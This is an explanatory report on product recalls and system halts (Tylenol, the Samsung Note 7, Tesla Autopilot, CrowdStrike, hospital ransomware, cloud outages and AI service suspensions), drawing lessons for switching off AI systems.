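The recalled stock was worth much less than its retail price. By that Friday, Extra-Strength Tylenol was nearly impossible to buy in Chicago and many other places. In surveys after the recall, 61% of people said they were unlikely to buy the capsules again, and half said the same about the tablets.

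Investors expected the damage to the brand to cost Johnson & Johnson much more than the recall. Klein (2021), in *Brand Names*, estimates that the company's stock-market value fell by $2 billion, or more than 20%, almost ten times its direct recall and litigation costs. The share price fell only about 15%, from just over $46, and then partly recovered. Klein's estimate is probably larger because it allows for a rising stock market. By either measure, spending $100 million to limit the damage to the brand was a sensible bet.

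It also helped that the public did not blame the company. In its surveys, 87% of Tylenol users said they realised the maker was not responsible for the deaths. The company could withdraw the capsules without admitting a fault, which Samsung could not do when its phones caught fire in 2016.

The victims' families thought the company was partly at fault because it should have known the capsules were easy to tamper with. They fought it for nearly eight years, and it made no settlement offer until the day before a trial was due to start in May 1991. The journalist Gardiner Harris, who has written a critical book about Johnson & Johnson, supports part of their argument. In an interview in the Fresh Air radio episode *Jon Hamm puts a twist on his Don Draper swagger* (2025), he says there had been smaller tampering incidents for years and that the company had long been considering sealed bottles.

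### How Tylenol came back

Burke announced on 11 November 1982, five weeks after the recall, that the capsules would return in packaging with three seals. The police had not caught the poisoner, and they never have. The company could add seals without waiting for an arrest, much as airports in 2001 could search their planes before anyone knew whether more attackers were at large.

Harris thinks the company could move so fast because it had already considered the seals. It also offered $2.50 coupons and sent 2,259 salespeople to persuade doctors and pharmacists to recommend Tylenol tablets. Retail Brew's *Total recall* (2022) reports that Tylenol's share of the painkiller market fell from about 37% to 7%, but was back to 30% a year later. The recall is only one of several possible reasons for the recovery, because the company had also sealed the bottles and started with a very strong reputation.

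Before the murders, the federal government had no standard for tamper-resistant packaging. The FDA then required such packaging for non-prescription drugs, and in 1983 Congress made tampering with consumer products a federal crime. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Cyanide, Tylenol and How Free Markets Make You Safer* presents the case as proof that companies protecting their profits can improve public safety. The profit motive did speed up Tylenol's return to stores. But Chicago had required tamper-resistant packaging five weeks before Burke unveiled Tylenol's, and if Harris is right, that motive had not been enough to get the bottles sealed before anyone died.

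The FBI's worry about encouraging criminals was reasonable. Authorities counted 270 tampering incidents in the month after the murders, according to Time. The recall probably wasn't the main cause of these incidents, since the strychnine case came before it and the murders were already on every television network.

Shops became quicker to act on a threat. Walgreen later removed Encaprin, a rival painkiller, from its shelves nationwide after an anonymous caller warned that it had been laced with cyanide. The caller had named a lot number that didn't exist and a city where the chain had no shops, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Walgreen Pulls Encaprin After Tampering Warning*. Encaprin's sales never recovered. A shop that stocks a dozen other painkillers loses almost nothing by pulling one, so it has little reason to check whether a threat is real.

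### The death that ended the capsules

Seals made tampering harder, but people could still pull the capsules apart. On 8 February 1986 Diane Elsroth, aged 23, died in Yonkers, New York, after taking Tylenol capsules that contained cyanide. No one found any sign of tampering on the bottle's seals. Five days later investigators found a second poisoned bottle in another shop nearby.

Johnson & Johnson first responded locally, as it had in 1982. It recalled capsules from one county and asked shops elsewhere to stop selling them, while the FDA told consumers nationwide to avoid every lot and strength, as Pink Sheet reported. On 17 February the company stopped making any non-prescription drugs in capsule form. Customers could switch to caplets, which are solid, capsule-shaped pills, and McNeil's plants were soon running triple time to supply them.

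Two days later a reporter asked Burke whether he was sorry that the company had not given up capsules after the Chicago murders. "Yes, indeed, I am," he replied. Moore's 1982 article suggests that the company kept them because they were more profitable. An Extra-Strength capsule sold for about 5½ cents, a penny more than a tablet containing the same drug, and capsules had driven much of the growth in painkiller revenue. Although the company was willing in 1982 to destroy $100 million of stock to save the brand, it would not give up capsules permanently.

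### When a company's interest favours a halt

A company has good reason to stop selling a product when the harm is sudden and easy to trace, customers have already stopped buying, and the product can return soon with a credible fix. A valuable brand strengthens the incentive. *The Impact of External Parties on Brand-Name Capital* (Mitchell 1989) found that among the tampering cases after 1982, only the 1986 Tylenol poisonings led to significant stock-market losses. The other painkillers had much weaker brands, so their makers had less to protect. Siomkos and Kurzbard (1994) report that a crisis that barely affects a well-known firm with a good image can devastate an unknown one, so an obscure company may also doubt that it would survive a recall.

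Johnson & Johnson behaved very differently over its talc-based baby powder. Harris says the company's documents show it knew of asbestos in the powder by the 1950s, and a 1982 study linked talc to ovarian cancer. The company did not withdraw the powder from the United States and Canada until 2020. Any cancer would appear decades after use, and particular cases were hard to trace to the powder, so customers kept buying it. No outsider had caused the problem either, and Harris thinks switching to cornstarch would have looked to the company like giving in to the people suing it. The company maintains that its products are safe and has won most of the ovarian cancer cases that went to trial. An AI developer whose own training methods had made a model harmful would have some of the same reasons to delay.

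The company did not always act promptly, even with Tylenol. In 2010 it recalled several Tylenol products over quality problems that made some users unwell but killed nobody. An FDA spokesman said McNeil's initial response was unsatisfactory and that "we repeatedly pressed them," according to The Christian Science Monitor's *With Tylenol recall 2010, a corporate icon stumbles* (2010).

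## The Samsung Galaxy Note 7 recall and the remote disabling of phones

In late 2016 Samsung could switch off phones it had already sold, which Johnson & Johnson could not do with the Tylenol bottles in people's homes. Samsung had sold about three million Galaxy Note 7s, and some had caught fire because of faulty batteries. American owners had returned more than 93% of theirs before Samsung and the mobile carriers began disabling the rest, so disabling mattered mainly for the few owners who had ignored two recalls and months of reminders.

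### Two recalls in a month

The Note 7 went on sale on 19 August 2016, and owners around the world soon reported fires. On 2 September Samsung stopped selling it and said it would recall the 2.5 million phones it had shipped.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which oversees recalls of most consumer goods in the United States, did not announce a formal recall until 15 September. Samsung executives later said they had notified the CPSC on 2 September, but critics thought the company should have involved the agency sooner. The CPSC's chairman, Elliot Kaye, dismissed the idea that a company acting alone would provide the best recall (Fortune, 2016).

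Two CPSC notices give the official American counts: *Samsung Recalls Galaxy Note7 Smartphones Due to Serious Fire and Burn Hazards* (2016) and, four weeks later, *Samsung Expands Recall of Galaxy Note7 Smartphones Based on Additional Incidents* (2016).

| | 15 September | 13 October |
|---|---|---|
| Phones recalled | About 1 million | About 1.9 million, including the first million |
| Reports of overheating | 92 | 96, including 23 since the first recall |
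| Reports of burns | 26 | 13 |
| Reports of property damage | 55 | 47 |

These figures are inconsistent, because adding 23 new reports to 92 gives 115, and the number of burns should not have halved. Samsung may have dropped some early reports after checking them, but neither notice explains the change. By either count, roughly one phone in 10,000 to 20,000 had overheated after only a few weeks of use. The notices list no deaths.

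Under the first recall, owners could choose a refund, a different phone or a new Note 7 with a battery from another supplier. About 90% took another Note 7, according to eWeek's *90% of Galaxy Note7 Owners Choosing a New Note7 as a Replacement*. Samsung gave the new phones a green battery icon to distinguish them from the old ones. Samsung Australia's *Samsung Electronics Australia confirms availability of Galaxy Note7 replacement stock* (2016) told customers that the icon meant a phone was "safe to use".

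Then some of the replacements caught fire too. Carriers and shops stopped handing them out, and on 10 October Samsung stopped making, selling and exchanging the Note 7. It ended production permanently the next day, without knowing what had gone wrong with the second battery. The 13 October recall covered every Note 7, and the notice specifically included phones with a green battery icon.

### The ban on aircraft

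On 14 October the US Department of Transportation's *Emergency Restriction/Prohibition Order* (2016) banned the phone from aircraft flying to, from or within the United States. From noon the next day, nobody could carry one on board, pack it in luggage or send it as air cargo. Airlines had to refuse boarding to anyone who wouldn't give up the phone. Violators risked a civil penalty of up to $179,933 a day and, if criminally prosecuted, up to ten years in prison.

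The department could act overnight because the law on hazardous materials already let the transportation secretary ban a shipment without notice or a hearing if there was an "imminent hazard". This means that serious harm is substantially likely before a formal proceeding could finish. Anyone who objected had 20 days to ask for a review, and the ban would stay in force until the secretary found that the hazard had ended.

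The US Department of Transportation tried weaker measures before banning the phone from aircraft. On 8 September, the FAA strongly advised passengers not to switch on or charge the phone during a flight. A week later, the department's hazardous materials agency required passengers to keep recalled phones switched off and out of checked luggage. The department imposed the complete ban only after the replacement phones had also failed. In the department's *DOT Bans All Samsung Galaxy Note7 Phones from Airplanes* (2016), the transportation secretary, Anthony Foxx, said, "Even one fire incident inflight poses a high risk of severe personal injury."

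Banning the phones from cargo aircraft also made it harder to send them back, so the department gave Samsung a special permit to ship them by road. Samsung sent staff to the 22 largest airports to help travellers return their phones.

The ban covered only aircraft, but it made the phone less useful everywhere, much as the airspace bans did for the 737 MAX. It also publicized the recall, because airlines had to warn passengers before every boarding. The government dropped that requirement in January 2017 but kept the ban (Lui, 2017, *Airlines Don’t Have to Warn You About Your Samsung Galaxy Note 7*).

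### How Samsung disabled the phones

Samsung and the carriers made the phones gradually less useful:

1. They sent owners 23 million text messages asking them to return their phones. A recall notice also appeared on the screen when someone plugged the phone in.
2. A software update stopped the battery from charging beyond 60%. Australian phones began installing it automatically on 21 September. American phones got it in November, with a reminder every time the owner charged the phone, restarted it or turned on the screen.
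3. Samsung lowered the cap in some markets. It planned a limit of 30% for Europe in December and introduced one of 15% in South Korea in January.
4. Carriers in New Zealand and Australia blocked the phones from their networks.
5. A final update stopped phones from charging at all and from connecting to mobile networks. Samsung released it in the United States from 19 December.

Carriers can block a phone from their networks without changing its software. Each phone has its own identity number, and carriers in New Zealand already kept a blacklist of the numbers of lost and stolen phones. They added the Note 7s from 18 November, according to the New Zealand Telecommunications Forum's *Samsung Note 7 Blacklisted by Telecommunications Industry*. Australian carriers cut them off from 15 December, as Gizmodo Australia's *Samsung Is Cutting The Galaxy Note7 Off From Australian Mobile Networks* (2016)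 reports. A blocked phone can still charge, and so can still catch fire, which means the block works only by giving the owner a reason to return it.

The updates directly restricted the battery, but they didn't reach every phone. Samsung Australia warned that phones bought abroad or from unauthorised sellers might not receive the same software. In South Korea, owners could decline the update. A Samsung spokeswoman said the company had to discuss its measures with regulators and carriers in each country (Lee, 2017, *Samsung tightens Note 7 battery restrictions here*).

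### What persuasion achieved and what disabling added

Most American owners gave up their phones while the phones still worked normally.

| Date | Share returned in the United States | Measures in place |
|---|---|---|
| 27 September 2016 | Over 60% of the phones in the first recall | An offer of an exchange or refund |
| 4 November | Nearly 85% of all Note 7s | The second recall, reminders and the aircraft ban |
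| 9 December | Over 93% | The 60% charging cap, with constant reminders |
| 11 January 2017 | Over 96% | The update that stopped charging, which carriers were still sending out |
| 24 January | 97% | The same update, now from all four big carriers |

The September figure, from Fortune (2016), measures something different from the others, because most of those owners received a replacement Note 7 and had to return that one too. The next two figures come from Samsung.

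Disabling the phones, and announcing it beforehand, can account for at most about four percentage points of the return rate, or some 76,000 of the 1.9 million American phones. Mishra (2017), in *More than 96% Galaxy Note 7 units have been returned to Samsung*, credits the update with getting the remaining owners to return their phones. But in the five weeks before 9 December, when Samsung had only capped charging, owners returned about half of the outstanding phones. In the next five weeks, they returned slightly less than half of the remainder. The final update therefore brought phones back no faster than the cap had. The last owners were probably the hardest to persuade, so the update may still have had more effect than these figures suggest.

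South Korea is a rough comparison because Samsung did not fully disable phones there during this period. The Korean return rate was only about 80% on 12 December, according to SamMobile (2016), and had passed 95% by 10 January. The main technical restriction in those weeks was the 60% charging cap. Reminders and a less convenient phone were apparently enough to persuade most Korean owners to return their phones as well.

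The main benefit of disabling the phones was that it made them safer even if their owners kept them, which the return rate doesn't measure. A phone that can't charge soon runs flat, and a flat battery has little energy left to start a fire. Roughly 57,000 phones in the United States had still not been returned in late January, and without the update all of them could have stayed in use.

Even a 93% return rate was unusually high for a recall. Pamela Gilbert, a former executive director of the CPSC, says in Consumerist's *Samsung Investigation Reveals New Details About Note7 Battery Failures* (2017) that return rates are often below 50%, even for car safety recalls. To encourage returns, Samsung offered a $100 credit to owners who took another Samsung phone and $25 to those who chose a refund or another brand. Tim Baxter, the president of Samsung America, thought the biggest reason for the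 high return rate was that Samsung could contact owners through the phone itself. Johnson & Johnson, by contrast, had to use news reports and advertising to reach people who had Tylenol at home.

### Verizon's objection

Samsung depended on carriers to deliver the final update in the United States, and Verizon, the largest, at first refused. Verizon said on 9 December that the update would put customers with no other phone at added risk, because they would be unable to reach family, emergency services or doctors.

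Verizon was right that disabling a phone can be dangerous. For someone without another phone, being unable to call an ambulance might well be a bigger risk than a fire, since fires had affected fewer than one phone in 10,000. But owners had had two months to exchange their phones for free, and a burning phone could also hurt people who had not chosen to keep it.

A week later, on 16 December, Verizon announced that it would send the update, but only from 5 January, so that customers could make emergency calls during the holiday travel season (Verizon, 2016). The delay made little practical difference. T-Mobile had started sending the update in late December, but AT&T also planned to start on 5 January, and Sprint on 8 January (Pressman, 2016).

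Some owners avoided the update. In mid-January, thousands of Verizon's customers were still using the phone, according to *Thousands of Verizon Customers Won't Turn in Samsung Galaxy Note 7 Phones* (Pressman, 2017). Verizon decided to redirect all their outgoing calls to customer service, except emergency calls to 911. It also said it might charge them the full price of the phone, since it had already refunded them.

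Redirecting calls addressed Verizon's original objection better than the update did, because a phone that can't charge soon runs out of power and can't call 911. But phones with redirected calls could still overheat. Verizon could not remotely remove the fire risk and still leave customers with a phone they could rely on in an emergency.

### Two batteries with different faults

Samsung published its explanation on 23 January 2017. It had assigned 700 engineers to test more than 200,000 phones and 30,000 separate batteries, and had hired three outside firms, UL, Exponent and TÜV Rheinland, to investigate. Batteries tested alone failed at about the same rate as complete phones, so Samsung concluded that the rest of the phone was not the cause.

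A phone battery contains two electrodes with a thin separator between them, rolled up inside a pouch. If the electrodes touch, the battery short-circuits and can catch fire. The original phones used batteries from Samsung SDI, a Samsung subsidiary. In these batteries, the pouch pressed on one corner of the roll and bent the negative electrode. The replacement phones used batteries from Amperex Technology. Poor welding had left sharp edges on some of these, which could cut through the insulation and the separator.

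Samsung found the first fault before 15 September and saw that Amperex's batteries did not have it. Its executives said this made them comfortable about switching suppliers, and the CPSC allowed Samsung to exchange the recalled phones for new ones. Samsung had shown that the new phones did not have the first fault, but this was little evidence that they had no other faults.

Ordinary testing could easily have missed the second fault. If a fault causes overheating in one phone in 10,000, a test of 1,000 phones has about a 90% chance of finding nothing. Testing 200,000 phones would produce about 20 failures, but a company that wants to restart sales within weeks is unlikely to test so many. Samsung tested that many after the Note 7 had failed twice.

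The explanation may also be incomplete. According to Samsung, UL found that thin separators could have contributed to the short circuits in both batteries. Qichao Hu, who runs a battery company, blames Samsung's attempt to fit a long-lasting battery into a very thin phone. If he is right, the design made manufacturing faults more dangerous, whichever supplier made the battery.

The CPSC was investigating independently but could not match Samsung's effort. In *Statement from Chairman Elliot F. Kaye* (2017), the chairman said Samsung had assigned more people to this one problem than his whole agency employed. The FAA had similarly relied on Boeing for much of what it knew about MCAS.

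### What it cost Samsung

Samsung expected to lose more than $5 billion in profit, according to Reuters' *Samsung Expects Another $3 Billion Hit to Profit From Note 7 Failure* (2016). About $2.3 billion of that was the direct cost of ending the Note 7, and about $3 billion was profit it would miss out on over the next six months because it had no Note 7s to sell. The total comes to roughly $1,700 for each phone sold, about twice the retail price.

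Samsung was large enough to absorb the loss, and it expected to sell more of its Galaxy S7 phones, which were a good fallback. By early November, most Americans who had given up a Note 7 had chosen another Samsung phone. Samsung's share price had fallen about 8% in the week it abandoned the Note 7.

The first exchange made the recall more expensive, because Samsung had to supply replacement phones and then take them back. Refunding everyone immediately would have avoided that expense, but Samsung would have had to give up the Note 7 while it still believed it had a safe version.

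By March 2017 Samsung had collected 97% of the phones worldwide and was preventing the rest from charging. It planned to recycle the materials and was considering selling some as refurbished phones, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *Samsung opens door to re-selling Note 7s as refurbished phones*.

### A recall that left two million Teslas on the road

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States, nearly all those it had sold there, without taking any of them off the road. The recall concerned Autosteer, the part of its Autopilot system that keeps a car in its lane while the driver supervises. After investigating crashes for two years, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had concluded that Tesla did too little to make sure drivers paid attention. Tesla disagreed with the analysis but sent the cars a software update that added warnings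 and stricter checks on drivers while still letting them use Autosteer.

American law calls this a recall because the manufacturer must notify owners of a safety defect and remedy it, whether or not the product goes back to a workshop. It was not a shutdown under the definition used here. Samsung's 60% cap on charging was also a remote change, since the phone still worked, but its final update was a halt.

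A remote change is much cheaper than a halt and needs no fallback, so a company may accept one on weaker evidence than it would need to withdraw a product. But the change protects people only if the engineers understand the problem and the change fixes it. Samsung could stop production in October 2016 without knowing why the replacement phones were burning, and that alone kept more of them from reaching customers. Tesla's drivers were still exposed to any danger that the update did not remove.

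In April 2024 NHTSA opened a new investigation into whether Tesla's Autopilot update was adequate, after further crashes involving cars that had received it. The agency noted that part of the remedy required owners to opt in and that drivers could easily reverse it. Samsung had the same problem with Korean owners who declined its updates. Developers of hosted AI models don't have this problem, but people who run an open-weight model can ignore a new version.

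## What unplanned computer outages show about working without digital systems

Computer outages usually come without warning, so people have to rely on whatever fallback they have at the time. By contrast, Samsung sent owners months of reminders before it disabled their phones, and Japan's utilities knew well in advance when each reactor would stop for inspection.

Researchers can also treat an outage as a natural experiment, an event that sorts people into groups almost at random. For example, a faulty update reaches some hospitals and not others for reasons that have little to do with how ill their patients are. If deaths then rise only where the computers failed, the outage is the most likely cause. This reasoning fails if the outage hits everyone, or if it mostly hits organisations that were already badly run.

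Outages are a weaker guide to long halts. Most last hours or days, and people expect the service to return, so they postpone work, stay late and accept risks they would not accept for a year. In a longer halt, the daily harm could grow as backlogs build and staff tire, or it could shrink as people have time to find substitutes, as Japan's utilities did.

### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that watches business computers for signs of an attack. On 19 July 2024 the company sent out a faulty update and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimated that the update had already affected 8.5 million Windows machines.

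The failure happened in four steps:

1. The update told Falcon to check 21 pieces of information, but another part of the program supplied only 20.
2. Falcon looked for the missing item and read a part of the computer's memory that it should not have touched.
3. Falcon runs in the core of Windows, where such an error crashes the whole machine.
4. The machine restarted, loaded Falcon and crashed again.

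Most of these computers crashed on startup before they could download a corrected file. Someone had to go to each one, start it in a restricted mode and delete the faulty file. CrowdStrike had stopped millions of computers remotely in little over an hour, but had no way to restart most of them remotely. Anyone designing an off switch for AI would want to avoid this.

The 8.5 million machines were less than 1% of all Windows computers, but large organisations such as airlines, banks and hospitals owned many of them. American, United and Delta all halted flights that Friday morning. American was close to normal by the weekend, but Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and estimated its losses at about $500 million. Southwest and Alaska, which did not use Falcon, had few cancellations.

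Delta's trouble continued after its computers were working again because the software that matched crews to flights could not process so many changes at once. Delta had aircraft and crews available but could not match them. Delta blamed CrowdStrike and said it relied on the affected products more heavily than its rivals did. Microsoft replied that Delta had neglected to modernise its systems, and that the crew software ran on other companies' technology. Both explanations may be right, since the crash created the backlog and the crew software then failed to clear it.

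Hospitals mostly recovered faster. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) were already scanning hospital networks over the internet to detect ransomware attacks when the outage began. In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, they report disruptions on 19 July at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals they could observe. The number of record-sharing connections that stopped responding rose from about 6 a day to 128. About 58% of the network outages they timed ended within six hours, and 8% lasted more than two days.

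The researchers then tried to identify what 1,098 of the disrupted services did. They classed 239 as directly relevant to patients, including access to health records, scans and fetal monitoring. More than half were irrelevant to care or impossible to identify.

These scans measured whether computers responded, not whether any patient was harmed. They also could not show which hospitals used Falcon. A separate fault in Microsoft's cloud service had begun the evening before and may have caused some of the disruptions.

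### What happened to patients when hospitals lost their computers

Ransomware attacks give better evidence of how outages affect patients because the disruption lasts longer. In these attacks, criminals encrypt a hospital's files and demand payment to unlock them. A hospital forced onto manual procedures by such an attack uses them for more than 24 days on average, at a cost of about $10 million, according to *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, a commentary on the CrowdStrike failure.

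The attack on Ireland's public health service in May 2021 was among the most extensive. It disabled all clinical and non-clinical systems, according to *Cybersecurity as it relates to perfusion*, a review for specialists in heart-lung machines. The health service caused part of the outage itself by switching off its network to stop the encryption from spreading. Staff worked on paper and used personal phones. The attackers handed over a decryption key within a week, but restoring nearly all the systems took until September.

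Ireland is a poor natural experiment because the attack left few comparable hospitals untouched. Attacks in the United States usually hit one hospital or chain at a time, leaving others for comparison. *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) used this to estimate the effect on patients covered by Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65. Patient numbers fell by 17 to 24% in the first week and recovered within three weeks. Among patients already in hospital when an attack began, the in-hospital death rate rose by 34 to 38%, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026).

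*Hacked to Pieces?*, an earlier draft by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, covers 74 attacks on 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021. The economists compared the attacked hospitals first with others in the same state, leaving out close neighbours that might have taken in diverted patients. They then compared them with hospitals that were attacked later, because criminals may choose a particular kind of hospital. The draft's figures differ somewhat from the published ones.

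| Medicare patients at attacked hospitals | Rise in the rate of death in hospital (draft figures) |
|---|---|
| Already admitted when the attack began | 21% or 36%, depending on the comparison |
| Already admitted, in the 31 most disruptive attacks | 36 to 55% |
| Already admitted, Black patients only | 62 to 73% |
| Admitted during the first week of the attack | 13 to 15% |

The draft's two main estimates amount to about one extra death for every 100 patients already in hospital, though the lower one is only marginally statistically significant. The economists found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge, so some of the people who died in hospital might otherwise have died soon after leaving it. But the effect was larger in the most disruptive attacks, as one would expect if losing the computers was killing people.

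The draft also reports that revenue from outpatient scans and other imaging fell by 44% in the first week, much more than the number of patients did, which suggests that doctors were treating people with less information. The number of staff providing care did not change noticeably.

Nearby hospitals took in most of the patients whom the attacked hospitals could not treat, and the economists found no rise in deaths at the nearby hospitals. A halt that stopped the same system in every hospital would remove this fallback. Rural patients may already have less of this protection, since the next hospital is often far away. *What happens to rural hospitals during a ransomware attack* reports that admissions fell by 14.7% at attacked rural hospitals, close to the 16.9% fall at urban ones.

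*Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, a systematic review, reports a smaller study in which survival in good neurological condition after a cardiac arrest outside hospital fell from 40% to 4.5% at hospitals near one that was attacked. The numbers were very small, and a single good outcome among 22 patients would give 4.5%. Still, averages across all patients could easily miss harm to people whose survival depends on fast treatment.

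The evidence from WannaCry, a 2017 attack that led British hospitals to cancel almost 20,000 appointments, is less convincing. *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality* found that English hospitals affected by the attack scored about 7 points worse on a mortality index that year. A disruption lasting days is unlikely to have changed an annual figure that much. Hospitals with outdated computers may have had other problems that raised their death rates.

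### Backups that failed with the original

The FAA stopped departures across the United States on 11 January 2023 because pilots could not get the safety notices they must check before take-off for hazards such as closed runways. The day before, a contractor synchronising the main database of notices with its backup had accidentally deleted files, and the system failed.

The FAA used a telephone hotline overnight, but it could not handle the morning traffic. The agency halted domestic departures for about an hour and a half. Airlines cancelled more than 1,300 flights that day and delayed about 10,000. Every aircraft, runway and radar could have worked normally, but the whole system had come to depend on a fairly minor information service. The FAA later set one backup database to copy changes after a one-hour delay, which gives staff time to catch an error before it spreads.

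Cloud computing has created more such control points. Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computers and storage to other companies. On 20 October 2025, two of its automated processes interfered with each other and erased the internet address of a database service in northern Virginia. Many other AWS services depended on that service. Engineers restored the address by hand within about three hours, but the last affected services took roughly 15 hours to recover, partly because they had to work through a backlog.

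Cloudflare, which carries traffic for about a fifth of the world's websites, failed on 18 November. A change to a database doubled the size of a file it used to detect automated visitors. The file exceeded a built-in limit and crashed software across Cloudflare's network, which cut off ChatGPT and many other services. Some customers wanted to route their traffic around Cloudflare but could not log in to its control panel, because the login page relied on one of the services that had failed.

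These failures had different causes, but in each case the tool people needed for recovery shared something with the broken system. The problem persisted in October 2026, when a power failure in one Google data centre zone in London took down 38 cloud services and disrupted Lloyds, HSBC, Revolut and Royal Mail (Dowling, 2026, *PHP2Shell was exploited before the patch shipped*).

### Taking websites offline on purpose

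The next day, 21 October 2026, organisations began taking their own websites offline. The PHP Foundation had released urgent fixes for two flaws in PHP, a programming language that about 70% of websites use. The flaws could let an attacker run commands on a web server without a password. Researchers had known about the underlying bugs since 2024 but thought nobody could exploit them. A security team then used AI to help find a way (Whittaker, 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*).

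The next day, 32 British government services were offline and four were partly unavailable, according to Xinhua's *32 British gov't services offline amid PHP security threat* (2026). A minister said this was mainly a precaution while staff installed the fixes. France's interior ministry put all its websites into maintenance, and Finland's state computing provider took public services offline. The BBC and local councils also rushed to protect their sites, according to McElroy's *UK orders dozens of official websites offline after flaw warnings* (2026).

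This was a deliberate partial halt that involved many separate decisions. Anyone can download PHP and run it, so its publisher could not switch off every copy. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations to install the fix, or to use a temporary protection if they could not. It advised them to consider going offline only if they could do neither quickly enough. The government could take down its own services, but it relied on advice for everyone else's.

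The halt caused little disruption because the people running each site could choose what to stop. A government spokesperson said no large public-facing services were affected. It was also clear from the start that a site could reopen once its owner had installed the fix. Three public bodies that had closed their sites had their homepages back by early the next afternoon.

It is harder to say how much the closures helped, because organisations were installing fixes and blocking suspicious traffic at the same time. AWS reported that attackers were widely exploiting the flaws and had tried to do so days before the announcement, but by the end of the month Whittaker judged that defenders had largely averted a wave of mass hacks. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the security industry overreacted, and people who order a successful halt should expect the same question.

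### When chatbots and coding assistants go down

Researchers have begun to use AI service failures in the same way. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a register of 5,868 outages at 30 AI and computing providers since the start of 2025. He compared it with records from Ethereum, a public blockchain where automated programs trade digital assets. The blockchain records every trade and every release of a new trading program, so Wu could separate the writing of software from its use.

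On the day of an eight-hour AI outage, the number of traders releasing a new program fell to about 67% of its usual level. It was 82% the next day, 66% on the third day and 123% on the fourth. Over the four days, releases were about 15% below normal. The margins of error are wide, and the rise on the fourth day could be chance, but the pattern fits traders finishing some of the delayed work once the service returned.

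Programs that were already running kept trading at 99% of their normal rate. Switching off an AI model therefore doesn't stop the software that people have built with it, unless that software needs the model to run. These trading programs have to act within milliseconds, far too fast to consult a chatbot. But many business applications send requests to a model while they run, and those would stop immediately.

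*Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) examined how human investors traded during eight ChatGPT outages in American trading hours in 2023, which lasted about two hours on average. Trading volume fell by roughly 10%, according to Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market*, an article from the researchers' university. The fall began about 30 minutes into an outage and was sharper for companies that had published news that day. The delay suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to digest information rather than to place trades. The effect is surprisingly large for a product then less than a year old, and with only eight outages, a few unusual trading days could have inflated it.

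Losing one model matters less when a similar one is available. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) tracked 297 software developers who had been using Claude Fable 5 before Anthropic withdrew it for 19 days in June 2026. Before the suspension, 82% of the code changes they submitted with a Claude model's help named Fable 5 as the model used. During the suspension, 75% named Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model that scored 11 percentage points lower on a standard coding test.

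Hua compared these developers with 8,908 others who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. Hua estimated that having Fable 5 raised the share of changes that projects accepted within a week by 1.4 percentage points, but the true effect could have been zero. The Fable 5 users submitted 4.8 changes a day before the model came out and 5.0 during the suspension. After Fable 5 returned, only 27% of their Claude-assisted changes named it.

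The acceptance rate is a weak measure of useful work, because it was already above 90% and the developers approved nearly all their own changes. They had also used Fable 5 for only three days, too little time to come to depend on it. The suspension is good evidence that a slightly weaker model is a workable fallback for programmers, but they never had to work without AI. *Beyond Code* (2025) also reports that Italy's 2023 ChatGPT ban had no significant overall effect on developers' output.

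*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which ten heavy users in South Korea were asked to give up chatbots for four working days and keep a diary. Some put tasks off until the study ended or abandoned them. Others accepted lower standards, for example by sending a professor an email in imperfect English. Web searches that had once seemed easy now felt laborious. Asking colleagues for help felt like imposing on them, although two participants found people more helpful than the chatbot. Several said they understood their work better and felt it was more their own.

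The diaries came from ten volunteers, six of them students, so they can't show how common these reactions are. The study probably also understates the difficulty, because people could avoid taking part at a bad time. One participant said she would not have joined if a coding assignment had been due that week.

### What predicts a quick recovery

People cope better when they have recently practised doing the work another way. Wu cites research in which customer support agents who had used an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace when it failed, apparently because they had learned from it. By contrast, one junior developer in the Korean study had grown so used to copying code to and from a chatbot that he called himself "a developer who can't even catch a bug." Tully and colleagues note that hospitals are often poorly prepared to use their manual procedures, and that using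 them is associated with more medical errors.

Manual work also takes more people. During a 2022 cyberattack on the hospital chain CommonSpirit Health, emergency nurses in Silverdale, Washington, reportedly called 911 because they had too many patients to look after. CrowdStrike's customers needed technicians to visit computers one at a time. An organisation that has cut staff because its software saves labour may have a written procedure for working without the software but too few people to carry it out.

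A fallback also has to be independent of whatever has failed. Hua's developers could switch to Opus 4.8 because the directive covered a particular model, but a failure of Anthropic's whole service would have made both models unavailable. Using a second AI company reduces that risk without removing it. Among the outages in Wu's register that affected developers and for which the AI provider gave a reason, 27% came from a cloud service the provider depended on. Two AI companies that rent computers from the same cloud provider could therefore fail at the same time.

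## AI systems that have already been halted, 2023 to 2026

Regulators have also halted AI systems. In 2023 Italy's privacy regulator forced ChatGPT offline in the country for four weeks, and California took one company's driverless taxis off its roads. In June 2026 a letter from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to cut off access to two of its models worldwide in less than five hours. Anthropic restored both, at least for some users, within three weeks.

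### Italy and California in 2023

On 30 March 2023 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. A bug had recently shown some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. The Garante also saw no legal basis for training the model on personal data and objected that OpenAI did not check users' ages. It had no special power over AI, but its power over data processing was enough, because nobody can run a chatbot without processing what people type into it. OpenAI blocked Italian users within about a day. In April the Garante listed the changes it wanted, and ChatGPT returned on 28 April with a fuller privacy notice, a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and an age check.

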